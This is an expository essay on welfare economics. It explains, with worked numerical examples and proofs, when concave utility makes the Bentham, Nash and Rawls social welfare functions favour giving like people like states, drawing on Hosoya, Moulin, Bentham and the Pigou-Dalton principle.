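# Concave utility and equal treatment: when social welfare functions favour putting like people in like states

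## The claim and the terms it uses

Welfare economics ranks social outcomes by how well off they leave people. One of its basic problems is how to share goods among people who would benefit from them equally. For example, two people with ten units of a good to divide might have the same utility function, which is a rule that gives each amount of the good a number for how well off it leaves its owner. They could have 5 units each, or one could have all 10. A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes based on people's utilities, and the question is whether such a function ranks 5 and 5 above 10 and 0.

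Let the social welfare function be the sum of the two utilities. If utility is the square root of the amount, the even split gives a total of about 4.47 and the uneven split, in which one person has everything, gives about 3.16, so the even split ranks higher. If utility is the square of the amount, the totals are 50 and 100, so the uneven split ranks higher. If utility equals the amount, both totals are 10. The social welfare function is the same in all three cases, so the differences in ranking come from the shape of the utility function.

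The square root is a concave function because each further unit adds less than the one before. Yuhki Hosoya's *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) states the general claim for two people who share a utility function. It assumes that the social welfare function is quasi-concave, a mild condition that almost all the usual ones meet. If the utility function is concave, bringing the two people's situations closer together does not lower welfare, and if it is strictly concave, doing so raises welfare in many cases. If the utility function is not concave, putting similar people in different situations may raise welfare. Hosoya concludes that concavity justifies the ethical principle that "like people should be in like states".

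The passage is a single paragraph in the introduction, which Hosoya offers without proof as a reason to care about concavity. The theorems in Hosoya's article (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 2022) instead cover when a utility function with meaningful differences exists and when it is concave. Concavity guarantees that moving people closer together does no harm, but a lack of concavity only means that moving them apart might do some good.

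### States and their averages

A state is everything about one person's situation that affects that person's utility, such as a bundle of goods, a job, or a place to live. Like people are people with the same utility function over states. The utility numbers can measure different things in different problems. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on comparing lists of utilities, Moulin uses the quantity of vitamins a person gets from fruit in one example and the distance from home to a public facility in another.

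"Closer together" has a definite meaning when states are bundles of goods. If one person has 8 kilos of rice and 2 litres of oil, and the other has 2 kilos and 6 litres, the midpoint is 5 kilos and 4 litres. With the totals fixed at 10 kilos and 8 litres, averaging means moving both people towards that midpoint, and separating means moving them away from it. A surgeon's job and a baker's job have no obvious midpoint, so the claim in this form covers only states that people can mix or divide.

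### Social welfare functions

Economists have an older test for comparing outcomes, named after Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible change would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The test doesn't help us choose how to divide the ten units because, as Moulin points out, when everyone wants more of a single good, every way of dividing it up is Pareto optimal, including giving it all to one person.

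In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that economists should stop there, because any further choice between outcomes rests on a value judgement and so lies outside economic science. Abram Bergson in 1938, and Paul Samuelson in 1947, took a different line. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of this debate, they agreed that the choice is a value judgement but denied that this puts it beyond economics. Their device was to write the judgement down as a function,

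W = W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where u₁ is the first person's utility, and so on. Anyone can then work out what a given judgement implies. If W is the sum, for instance, utilities of 8 and 2 have the value 10.

A Bergson-Samuelson function depends only on people's utilities, so it gives two outcomes with the same utilities the same value, however differently they distribute goods. It can therefore favour putting like people in like states only because of how those states affect their utilities.

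Adding up different people's utilities also assumes that those utilities can be compared. Bergson and Samuelson accepted, according to HET Website, that they cannot be, while Moulin's approach starts from the assumption that they can. Calling two people alike here makes the same assumption as Moulin, because it means that the same state gives both of them the same utility.

The usual functions are also monotonic, so a gain to one person with no loss to anyone else never lowers welfare. They are symmetric too, so swapping two people's utilities leaves welfare unchanged, and utilities of 8 and 2 give the same welfare as 2 and 8. Moulin regards symmetry as the equal treatment of equals. Hosoya's paragraph does not mention it, but the claim depends on symmetry. Suppose that W counts the first person's utility three times and the second person's once. With square-root utility, which is strictly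 concave, giving all ten units to the first person yields a welfare of about 9.49, while an even split yields about 8.94.

### Two places where concavity can enter

A person's utility function can be concave, and so can the social welfare function. The two kinds of concavity are easy to confuse because the same mathematics describes both.

A utility function u is concave if the utility of an average of two states is at least the average of their utilities. For the midpoint of states x and y this says

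u(½x + ½y) ≥ ½u(x) + ½u(y).

The square root satisfies the inequality. For example, its value at 5 units is 2.24, while the average of its values at 0 and 10 is 1.58. It is strictly concave because the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ. The square is not concave, since its value at 5 is 25, which is less than 50, the average of its values at 0 and 10. If a continuous function satisfies the inequality at the midpoint of every pair of points, it also satisfies it for every other weighted average.

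Equivalently, the first half of the move from x to y must add at least as much utility as the second half. Under the square root, going from 0 to 5 units adds 2.24 and going from 5 to 10 adds 0.93. Hosoya calls this condition a generalised version of Gossen's first law, the nineteenth-century principle that further units of a good bring less and less extra satisfaction. With several goods, the condition is stronger than the familiar law because it applies to every direction in which a bundle can grow. For example, if utility is the amount of bread times the amount of butter, each extra slice of bread adds no more utility than the one before when butter is held fixed, and the same holds for butter when bread is held fixed. But one unit of each, which is halfway between nothing and two units of each, has a utility of 1. The average utility of those two endpoints is 2 (from 0 and 4), so the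 function is not concave.

Quasi-concavity is weaker, requiring only that an average of two states is never worse than the worse of the two. The square of the amount, which failed the test for concavity, passes this one, since the average has a utility of 25 and the worse state has a utility of 0. Economists freely assume quasi-concavity, which depends only on how a person ranks states. Concavity also depends on the size of the differences in utility, which is harder to determine.

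The same definitions apply to W, with lists of utilities in place of bundles of goods. If W is the product of two utilities, the lists (9, 1) and (1, 9) both have the value 9, and their average (5, 5) has the value 25, which is consistent with quasi-concavity. If W is instead the sum of squared utilities, it is not quasi-concave, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have the value 100 and their average (5, 5) has the value 50. Moulin observes that this function actively promotes inequality, since it always favours giving all the utility to one person.

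Moulin relates the point to the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which welfare should not fall when a transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them and leaves the total unchanged. A welfare function that applies an increasing function g to each person's utility and adds up the results satisfies the principle exactly when g is concave. The plain sum leaves utilities as they are, so it is a borderline case that neither rewards nor penalises equality of utility. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, illustrates this with a sum that ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above 50 and 50.

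The sum therefore ranked 5 and 5 above 10 and 0 in the square-root case entirely because of the utility function. Someone who does not care about equality of utility could still have good reason to divide the ten units evenly.

### The three functions and their names

Three social welfare functions recur throughout the subject. In their symmetric forms they are as follows.

| Function | Formula | Value at utilities 8 and 2 | Value at 5 and 5 |
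|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 10 | 10 |
| Nash | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, with utilities counted from a stated zero | 16 | 25 |
| Rawls | the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ | 2 | 5 |

In *A Story of Consistency*, Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023) describe the first as neutral about inequality of utility and the last as extremely averse to it. Moulin places the Nash function between them as a sensible compromise.

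The sum is aptly named after Jeremy Bentham. The first chapter of his *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) defines the interest of a community as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it", and an individual's interest as a total of pleasures less pains. Modern utility numbers need not measure pleasure, but they are added up as Bentham added interests. Some scholars doubt that this sum was the whole of his view. Kaswan (2008), in *Happiness, Well-Being, and William Thompson's Social(ist) Utilitarianism*, cites a reading by Rosen on which the greatest happiness principle aimed at an equal quantity of happiness for every member of the community.

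In 1950, John Nash studied what two rational bargainers would agree on, and concluded that they would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if talks broke down. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned this product into a social welfare function in 1979, measuring each person's utility from a state that is very bad for everybody. The ranking can depend on which state counts as zero. Utilities of 8 and 2 tie with utilities of 4 and 4, since both products are 16. If the zero is set one unit lower, the first pair becomes 9 and 3, with a product of 27, and the second becomes 5 and 5, with a product of 25. The unequal pair now ranks higher, although nobody's situation has changed.

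The Rawlsian social welfare function is the least aptly named. Economists commonly credit John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the rule of maximising the utility of the worst-off person, whom HET Website calls "society's least happy member". But Rawls's difference principle is about primary goods, such as income, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect, which people need whatever else they want from life. Moulin explains these goods as a stand-in for welfare that leaves each person's private satisfactions out of public assessment. The principle therefore concerns the people with the smallest share of primary goods, who may not be the least happy. A result about the curvature of utility applies to the economists' Rawlsian function, and only indirectly to Rawls's own theory.

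### Bentham's argument for equality

Bentham also combined the sum with diminishing returns to wealth, some two centuries before Hosoya's article. The argument is in the sixth chapter of his *Principles of the Civil Code*, titled "Propositions of Pathology on which the advantage of Equality is founded". Pathology here means the study of feelings and their effects on happiness. The chapter sets aside differences in people's sensibility, so in effect it treats them as like people.

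Kaswan quotes the propositions from another English version of the text. In that version, every portion of wealth has a corresponding portion of happiness, and the richer of two people has more happiness. But the richer person's excess of happiness is smaller than their excess of wealth, and the more unequal the fortunes, the less likely happiness is to be unequal to the same degree. So the closer the shares are to equality, the greater the total happiness.

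Strictly, the conclusion needs a stronger premise than that happiness grows less than in proportion to wealth. Suppose that 4, 5 and 6 units of wealth bring happiness of 4, 4.1 and 4.9. Happiness grows proportionally less than wealth at each step, but shares of 4 and 6 produce a total of 8.9, while an even split produces only 8.2. Bentham states the stronger premise, strict concavity, in *Pannomial Fragments*, where he says that the second particle of wealth produces less happiness than the first, the third less than the second, and so on. He thought the effect was strong, and doubted whether ten thousand times the wealth would in general bring even twice the happiness.

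*Pannomial Fragments* then works through transfers between two people. If they have equal fortunes and one gives some wealth to the other, the gainer gains less happiness than the loser loses. This is Hosoya's claim for the case of one good, strictly concave utility and the Bentham function, where giving two like people different amounts lowers the total. But if £1 a year passes from someone with £100,000 to someone with £10, total happiness rises.

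Another of Bentham's cases does not fit the pattern. When £1 passes from an income of £100,000 to one of £99,999, Bentham thinks total happiness falls. But the transfer swaps the two incomes, so total happiness could not change if it depended on income alone. Bentham must be counting the loss itself as an evil. Kaswan notes that Bentham elsewhere writes of a "pain of disappointment" when expectations fail. A utility function can allow for this only if a person's state includes what they used to have.

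Bentham still did not recommend equal fortunes. *Pannomial Fragments* grants that the immediate effects alone would justify taking from the richest until fortunes were equal or very nearly so. But it adds that such a policy would alarm everyone with something to lose, and that people would have no reason to work once they could not count on keeping what they made. In the *Civil Code*, Bentham writes that when security of property and equality conflict, "equality should give way", and that a legislator can at most diminish inequality. The case for even shares compares divisions of a fixed total, and Bentham objects that the total would not stay fixed under a policy of levelling.

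## Why concave utility favours bringing like people closer together

Suppose for now that the total stays fixed. Ann and Bob are alike and have the same concave utility function u. Ann's state is x and Bob's is y. Each moves the same fraction t of the way towards the other's state, so Ann ends up with (1 − t)x + ty and Bob with tx + (1 − t)y, which always add up to x + y. If they start with 8 and 2 units of a good, t = ⅓ takes them to 6 and 4, and t = ½ takes them both to 5.

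The claim is that this move never lowers welfare if W is monotonic, symmetric and quasi-concave. The proof goes as follows.

1. **Concavity.** Each new state is a weighted average of x and y. So Ann's new utility is at least (1 − t)u(x) + tu(y), and Bob's is at least tu(x) + (1 − t)u(y).
2. **Monotonicity.** More utility is never worse, so welfare after the move is at least the welfare of the list that contains just these two minimum values.
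3. **Symmetry and quasi-concavity.** The list of minimum values is a mixture of the original list (u(x), u(y)) and its swapped copy (u(y), u(x)). By symmetry, the original and the copy have the same welfare. By quasi-concavity, a mixture of them has at least that much.

In symbols,

W(Ann's new utility, Bob's new utility) ≥ W((1 − t)u(x) + tu(y), tu(x) + (1 − t)u(y)) ≥ W(u(x), u(y)).

Other people's utilities stay the same throughout, so the argument holds in a population of any size. With square-root utility and a move from 8 and 2 to 5 and 5, the numbers are:

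| | Utilities | Bentham | Nash | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 8 and 2 | 2.83 and 1.41 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 1.41 |
| Mixture of that list and its swapped copy | 2.12 and 2.12 | 4.24 | 4.50 | 2.12 |
| Shares of 5 and 5 | 2.24 and 2.24 | 4.47 | 5.00 | 2.24 |

The Bentham function does not rise between the first row and the second, so its whole increase comes from the concavity of u. The Nash and Rawls functions rise at both points because they also favour equality of utility. *Utilitarianism or Welfarism* (Gravel and Moyes, 2011) describes this as a "double concern" for less inequality.

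Like Bentham, Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, concluded that equal incomes produce the most welfare from a given total. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, prove the same result for many people, several goods and a wide class of welfare functions. They use the argument above but average everyone's shares at once. An equal share of the total gives each person at least as much utility as the average under any other division.

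### Why strict concavity helps only "in many cases"

Hosoya does not say when strict concavity makes averaging raise welfare. If Ann and Bob are in different states and each moves part of the way toward the other's, strict concavity makes their utilities strictly higher than the minimum values in the proof. This move always raises the sum of utilities. If there is nobody else, it also always raises the product of their utilities and the lower of the two.

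The exceptions arise only when there is a third person. Suppose Cat has 1 unit while Ann and Bob move from 8 and 2 to 5 and 5. Cat is the worst off before and after, with a utility of 1, so the value of the Rawls function does not change. If Cat instead has nothing, her utility is 0, so the Nash product is 0 before and after.

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes two requirements that explain the difference. The strong Pareto principle requires welfare to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses, while the weak principle requires a rise only when everyone gains. The Bentham function meets the strong principle, as does the Nash function when everybody's utility is above zero. The Rawls function meets only the weak one. Leximin, a variant of the Rawls rule, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, so it would count the move from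 8, 2 and 1 to 5, 5 and 1 as an improvement.

### Dropping the premises one at a time

The earlier example, in which utility is the square of the amount, shows that the claim can fail without concavity. For some welfare functions the claim holds under a weaker condition than concavity, but for the Bentham function it still requires some condition on utility.

Without monotonicity, bringing like people closer together can lower welfare even when both gain. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have utility equal to the number of slices of bread they can butter, and that an ounce of butter covers two slices. This utility is a concave function of bread and butter. Ann has 2 slices and 4 ounces, and Bob has 4 slices and 1 ounce, so each can butter 2 slices. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other's original bundle, Ann has 2.5 slices and 3.25 ounces and can butter 2.5 slices, while Bob has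 3.5 slices and 1.75 ounces and can butter 3.5. Both gain, but the gap between their utilities grows from 0 to 1. Welfare therefore falls if W is minus this gap, which is symmetric and quasi-concave but not monotonic.

Without quasi-concavity, a symmetric and monotonic W can favour unequal shares, even when utility is concave. For example, if W is the utility of the best-off person and utility is the square root of a person's share, W is 2.83 when two people have shares of 8 and 2, but only 2.24 when they have 5 each.

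Unequal weights have already shown that the claim needs symmetry, which quasi-concavity does not supply. Let W = 2u₁ + u₂, so that Ann's utility counts twice. This function is monotonic and, like any weighted sum, quasi-concave. Suppose utility is the square root of a person's share and there are ten units to divide. At the best split, an extra unit adds as much to welfare in Ann's hands as in Bob's, so 2/√x = 1/√(10 − x), where x is Ann's share. Ann therefore gets 8 units and Bob 2. Welfare is then 7.07, and moving to equal shares lowers it to 6.71. The proof breaks down because the swapped list, with Bob on 8 units and Ann on 2, is worth only 5.66, and quasi-concavity guarantees only that a mixture of the two lists is worth at least that much.

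The same formula arises if W is a plain sum of utilities but Ann gets twice as much utility as Bob from any share, so the claim covers only like people.

The proof needs symmetry only between the people whose states change. *On the Curvature Properties of “Long” Social Welfare Functions* (2023) studies a function by Jorgenson and Slesnick that weights households differently according to their size and other attributes, but gives households with the same characteristics the same weight. The claim still holds with unequal weights of that kind. Foster and colleagues mention another way to deal with unequal weights. If Ann and Bob are equally likely to be the one who counts double, equal shares give higher expected welfare (6.71) than shares of 8 and 2 (6.36).

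### The Pigou-Dalton principle and Schur-concavity

For a single good, the claim is a version of the Pigou-Dalton principle, which began as a view about income. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou argued that a transfer from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction, since it meets more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. Dalton used the idea to test measures of inequality. Any transfer from a richer to a poorer person should reduce measured inequality, unless it is larger than the gap between them. The transfer does the most good when it equals half that gap, which is 3 units for shares of 8 and 2.

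The principle can be applied to utility itself in a weak or a strict form. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) requires only that a transfer of utility not lower welfare, because the Bentham function would fail a stricter requirement. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) uses the strict form, in which welfare must rise. The Bentham function fails the strict form for transfers of utility, but satisfies it for transfers of income if everyone has the same strictly concave utility function.

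Even the weak form rules out some functions. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* examines a family of functions that trade fairness off against total utility, and finds that some of them decrease in value when a better-off person gives utility to a worse-off one.

In the table above, going from the first row to the second is a transfer of utility. Ann's falls from 2.83 to 2.12, Bob's rises from 1.41 to 2.12, and the total stays at 4.24. The proof uses symmetry and quasi-concavity only to show that this does no harm. A single property called Schur-concavity can replace them both. It says that welfare never falls when each person's utility gives way to a weighted average of everyone's utilities, provided that the weights form a bistochastic matrix. This is a square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. For Ann and Bob the table is

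| | Weight on u(x) | Weight on u(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 − t | t |
| Bob | t | 1 − t |

which contains exactly the weights in the proof. With t = 1 the two utilities trade places. Since swapping them and swapping them back must both do no harm, a Schur-concave function is always symmetric, as Gravel and Moyes point out.

For incomes, the rule that a sum of concave functions satisfies the principle dates from a 1970 article by Anthony Atkinson. According to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020), Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett showed in *Notes on the measurement of inequality* (1973) that any increasing, symmetric and quasi-concave function of incomes satisfies it, so welfare need not be a sum.

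Schur-concavity is a weaker condition than symmetry and quasi-concavity together. For two people, let W be the larger of total utility and three times the lower utility. W is 6 at both (2, 2) and (6, 0) but only 5 at their average, (4, 1), so it is not quasi-concave. It is still Schur-concave, because a transfer of utility that narrows the gap leaves the total unchanged and raises the lower utility. The claim therefore holds for W.

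When there are more than two people, the principle leaves many distributions unranked. It ranks two distributions of the same total only if a series of transfers from richer to poorer people leads from one to the other. This requires the poorest tenth to have at least as large a share in the more equal distribution, the poorest fifth likewise, and so on. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship checked this condition on Simon Kuznets's income data for twelve countries around 1950, using income shares to remove differences in average income. The condition failed for 50 of the 66 pairs of countries, so concavity alone did not determine which country in those pairs had the better distribution.

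### Bundles of several goods

The proof also works with several goods, provided that Ann and Bob move the same fraction of the way towards each other in every one.

Suppose Ann and Bob eat rice and wheat, and each person's utility is the square root of their total kilos of food. Ann has 8 kilos of rice and 2 of wheat, and Bob has 2 of rice and 8 of wheat. Ann then gives Bob 1 kilo of rice, a sixth of the gap between them, and Bob gives Ann 5 kilos of wheat, five-sixths of the gap. Ann now has 7 kilos of each good and Bob has 3 of each. Both goods are more evenly spread, with a split of 7 and 3 instead of 8 and 2. But Ann has 14 kilos of food and Bob has 6, whereas each had 10 before. The sum of utilities falls from 6.32 to 6.19, the product from 10 to 9.17, and the lower utility from 3.16 to 2.45.

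Foster and colleagues attribute the general condition to Serge-Christophe Kolm, who found in 1977 that welfare is sure to improve only if the same bistochastic matrix smooths every good. They show that market prices allow more comparisons, because people's choices at those prices carry information about their utility function. Suppose everyone in one allocation has the best bundle they can afford at market prices, and a second allocation has the same total. If the cost of people's bundles at those prices is more equal in the first allocation, it has higher welfare, whether or not the goods moved in proportion.

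### Transfers that leak or change prices

Pigou and Dalton both limited their claims to transfers that leave the total unchanged. Suppose that Ann gives up 3 of her 8 units but some are lost on the way to Bob. With square-root utility, the sum of utilities still rises if at least 2.03 of the 3 units arrive. The product rises if more than 1.2 units arrive, and the Rawls function rises if any amount does.

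With no leak, the transfer does not lower any of the three functions, for any concave u. With a leak, the result depends on both W and the exact shape of u. For example, u is concave if utility equals the amount, but any leak then lowers the sum of utilities. Gravel and Moyes state a test for when a change does not lower any monotonic, Schur-concave function. The lowest utility must not fall, nor the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the sum for everyone. For Ann and Bob, this means that neither the Rawls function nor the Bentham function may fall.

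A stronger principle, Hammond equity, drops the condition that the total stays fixed. It requires that welfare not fall when a better-off person loses and a worse-off person gains, however large the loss and small the gain, as long as the better-off person remains better off. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* presents it alongside the Pigou-Dalton principle. The Rawls function satisfies Hammond equity, but the Bentham function does not. Anyone who wants equal shares even when they greatly reduce the total therefore needs something like Hammond equity, because concave utility does not guarantee that result.

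Transfers from rich to poor can also lower total utility when no goods are lost, because people may trade afterwards and change prices. Foster and colleagues construct an example with three people who have the same strictly concave utility function. Two of them start with 8 units of one good and 4 of another, and the third has ten times as much of each. The rich person gives a little to one poor person and much more to the other. Both poor people spend all their extra income on the first good, whereas the rich person would have spent only half of it on that good, so its relative price rises by a sixth. The person who received the small gift can now afford less than before, so their utility falls from 600 to about 593. Total utility falls from about 1,810 to about 1,803.

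This does not contradict the proof, which compares the bundles people end up consuming. The gifts brought the starting bundles closer together, but trade then changed them. Foster and colleagues prove that a more equal distribution of income always gives higher welfare when there are only two people and a unique set of market prices.

### When people care about the distribution itself

So far, Ann's utility has depended only on her own share. Schwartz and Winship list this as a standard assumption in the literature on inequality. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, objects that people may also care about how others fare, and may want either more or less inequality.

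A slight taste for inequality is enough to overturn the result. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's utilities each equal the square root of their own share, plus 0.02 for every unit of difference between the two shares. At 8 and 2, the gap adds 0.12 to each person's utility, for a total of 4.48, while equal shares give 4.47. If they disliked the gap by the same amount, the advantage of equal shares would be larger than if they were indifferent to it. The proof still works if each person's utility is concave in the two shares jointly and swapping the shares swaps the two utilities. A dislike proportional to the gap preserves this concavity, but a liking for the gap does not.

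Pigou thought concern for relative income strengthened the case for transfers. Much of the satisfaction rich people get from their income comes from having more than others, and they keep that satisfaction if all rich people's incomes fall together.

Economists disagree about whether a welfare function should count altruism and jealousy. Manski quotes Marc Fleurbaey, who explains that economists usually ignore these feelings so that people's resources do not depend on who feels benevolent or malevolent towards them. Manski also quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who think it makes little sense to design policy as if people cared only about their own consumption when many do not. Manski sides with Fehr and Charness, so he can no longer guarantee that concavity in people's own states is enough to favour bringing like people closer together.

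In Manski's own example, a planner can offer a useful option to some people but perhaps not to everyone. Everybody would gain from equal opportunity, so the planner must weigh the benefit of the option against people's dislike of its unequal spread. Suppose that having the option is worth 1 on average, and that if a fraction φ of people have it, everyone loses 4φ(1 − φ). This loss is zero if nobody or everybody has the option, and greatest if half do. Offering it to half the population adds 0.5 to average utility but takes away 1, so offering it to nobody is better. The planner should offer it only if more than three-quarters of people can have it. The planner favours equal treatment here because people value it directly, not because of the curvature of their utility from the option.

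## How much concavity the Bentham, Nash and Rawls functions each require

Suppose again that people care only about their own states. If utility is concave, averaging those states does not lower social welfare under the Bentham, Nash or Rawls function, but only the Bentham function requires concavity for this. The other two also favour equality of utility, so they can favour averaging even when it lowers total utility.

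Suppose Ann's utility is 8 and Bob's is 2, and both move to the midpoint between their states. Since they are alike, they end up with the same utility. Under the Bentham function, the move doesn't lower social welfare if this new utility is at least 5, because 5 + 5 = 8 + 2. Under the Nash function, it has to be at least 4, because 4 × 4 = 8 × 2. Under the Rawls function, it has to be at least 2, which was Bob's original utility.

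These minimum values are the arithmetic mean of 8 and 2, their geometric mean (the square root of their product) and the smaller of the two. If averaging is to do no harm for any pair of states, utility at the midpoint must reach the relevant value every time. So each welfare function places its own condition on u:

| Function | Utility at the midpoint of x and y must be at least | Condition on u |
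|---|---|---|
| Bentham | ½u(x) + ½u(y) | concave |
| Nash | √(u(x) × u(y)) | log-concave: the logarithm of u is concave |
| Rawls | the smaller of u(x) and u(y) | quasi-concave |

When u is continuous and positive, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. Concavity implies log-concavity, which implies quasi-concavity, because the arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, which is at least the smaller number.

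### Proving the three conditions

The earlier proof showed that concavity is sufficient for the Bentham function. It is also necessary. Suppose that averaging never lowers the sum of utilities. Then moving two people from states x and y to the midpoint z never lowers it, so u(z) is at least ½u(x) + ½u(y). This is the concavity inequality for midpoints. The point a quarter of the way from x to y is the midpoint of x and z, so its utility is at least ½u(x) + ½u(z), and therefore at least ¾u(x) + ¼u(y). Repeating the step covers eighths, sixteenths and so on, and continuity covers all the fractions in between. Hosoya uses the same argument to derive concavity from the generalised version of Gossen's law.

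The Nash result follows from the Bentham result because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms does not change which of two products is larger. So the Nash function ranks outcomes for people with utility u just as the Bentham function would for people with utility log u. Concavity of log u is therefore necessary and sufficient to ensure that averaging never lowers the Nash product.

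The Rawls function requires u to be quasi-concave. The new states both lie on the straight line between x and y, so if u is quasi-concave, neither is worse than the worse of x and y, and the minimum utility does not fall. If u is not quasi-concave, there are two states with a point between them that is worse than both, and moving Ann to that point lowers the minimum.

Hosoya says that without concavity, putting like people in different states may raise welfare. For the Bentham function, there is always some total for which it does. If u is not concave, there are two states whose average utility is higher than the utility of their midpoint, so two people at the midpoint have a higher total utility if they move apart to those states. But the same u may still be log-concave, in which case the Nash function never favours such a move, or quasi-concave, in which case the Rawls function never does.

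With a single good that everyone wants more of, the Bentham function requires that each further unit add no more utility than the one before. The Nash function requires that each further unit raise utility by no larger a percentage than the one before. Suppose a person's utility is 1 with no units and doubles with each unit. The product of two people's utilities is then 1,024 however they divide ten units, while the sum is 1,025 if one person gets all ten but only 64 if each gets five. The Rawls function requires nothing of the curvature of u. It never favours unequal shares of such a good, because an equal share is never less than the smaller of two unequal shares.

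### Ten units of one good, and twenty litres of paint

The utility functions x² and exp(x²/10), where x is the amount, separate the three conditions. The second function rises much faster.

| Utility | Shares | Bentham | Nash | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 10 and 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 5 and 5 | 50 | 625 | 25 |
| exp(x²/10) | 10 and 0 | 22,027 | 22,026 | 1 |
| exp(x²/10) | 5 and 5 | 24.4 | 148 | 12.2 |

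With a utility of x², only the Bentham function favours giving everything to one person. The Nash function favours equal shares because the logarithm of x² is 2 log x, which is concave. It favours them even over unequal shares that leave both people with something. Shares of 9 and 1 give utilities with a product of 81, compared with 625 for shares of 5 and 5.

The logarithm of exp(x²/10) is x²/10, which is not concave, so the Nash function now favours 10 and 0 as well. The Rawls function still favours equal shares, as it does for any utility function that rises with the amount.

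With two goods, even the Rawls function can favour unlike states. Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 litres of white paint and 10 litres of blue between them. Each wants to paint a room in one colour, so each person's utility is the larger of their two amounts, max(x, y). If Ann has all the white paint and Bob has all the blue, both have a utility of 10. If they share both colours equally, each has 5 litres of each colour and a utility of 5. Sharing lowers the Bentham function from 20 to 10, the Nash function from 100 to 25 and the Rawls function from 10 to 5.

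Ann and Bob are as well off as each other in both cases, but both are better off with different colours. Any social welfare function that rises when everyone gains must therefore rank different colours higher. The same happens whenever a continuous u is not quasi-concave, because some midpoint is then worse than both of the states it lies between. Quasi-concavity, the condition for the Rawls function, is therefore the weakest condition that any social welfare function of this kind can require.

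### The power family

The three functions belong to a larger family, which Moulin derives from three requirements on a continuous, monotonic and symmetric social welfare function. First, people who have the same utility in two outcomes should not affect how those outcomes rank. This means that the function must rank outcomes by a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ) for some increasing function g. Second, multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number should leave the ranking unchanged, which leaves only powers and the logarithm as choices for g. Third, the function should satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, which rules out powers above 1. The remaining functions, for positive utilities, are

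W_p = u₁^p/p + … + uₙ^p/p, for any p up to 1 except 0,

W₀ = log u₁ + … + log uₙ.

Dividing by p makes welfare rise with utility even when p is negative. The Bentham function is the case p = 1, and the Nash function is the case p = 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the ranking approaches leximin, which is the Rawls function with its tie-breaking rule. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) uses the same family and interprets a smaller power as more concern for equality between individuals.

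Each function in the family ranks lists of utilities by their power mean,

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p)/n)^(1/p),

where M₀ is the geometric mean. The power mean is the utility that would give the same welfare if everyone had it. For utilities of 8 and 2, it is 5 at p = 1, 4 at p = 0, 3.2 at p = −1 and about 2.14 at p = −10, and it approaches 2 as p falls further.

Averaging never lowers W_p exactly when u^p/p is concave. The reasoning for the Nash function applies here too, because W_p is the Bentham function with u^p/p in place of u. At p = 1, the condition is that u be concave. As p approaches 0, it becomes that log u be concave, because (u^p − 1)/p approaches log u and differs from u^p/p only by a constant. As p approaches minus infinity, the condition weakens to quasi-concavity, which requires utility at an average of two states to be at least the smaller of the two utilities.

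The highest power that meets the condition is a measure of how concave a utility function is. For shares between 0 and 10 units:

| Utility from x units | Highest p at which averaging never lowers W_p |
|---|---|
| √x | 2 |
| x | 1 |
| x² | ½ |
| 2ˣ | 0 |
| 1/(11 − x) | −1 |
| exp(x²/10) | none, but the Rawls function meets its own condition |

In every row but the last, welfare at the highest power depends only on the total amount of the good, so all divisions of ten units tie. The first row lies outside Moulin's family because p = 2 violates the Pigou-Dalton principle. Sufficiently concave utility can still offset such a welfare function's preference for unequal utilities. When utility is the square root of the amount, squaring it gives back the amount.

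In the last row, every finite power fails for some pairs of shares but not all. At p = −1, for example, welfare is −0.16 for shares of 5 and 5 and −1.00 for 10 and 0, so equal shares rank higher. But if there are only two units to divide, welfare is −1.81 for shares of 1 and 1 and −1.67 for 2 and 0, so giving both units to one person ranks higher.

For one good and a smooth, increasing u, calculus gives a direct test. The second derivative of u^p/p is never positive if

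u × u″ ≤ (1 − p) × (u′)²,

where u′ is the utility added by a small further amount, per unit, and u″ is the rate at which u′ changes. Concave utility has a u″ of zero or less, so it passes for every p up to 1. If u″ is positive, p has to be low enough to make up for it. With u = x², the left side is 2x² and the right side is (1 − p) × 4x², which gives p ≤ ½, as in the table.

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) writes the family with α = 1 − p, so the Bentham function has α = 0 and the Nash function has α = 1. The social value of a further unit of utility then has an elasticity of −α with respect to a person's present utility. At α = 1, a further unit is worth half as much if it goes to someone with twice the utility. The study surveys people about the social value of an extra unit at seven levels of utility, from 3 to 9, measured by life satisfaction. Anyone who accepts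 such answers as a guide to α can also use them to work out how far utility can depart from concavity before averaging does harm, since the test above becomes u × u″ ≤ α × (u′)².

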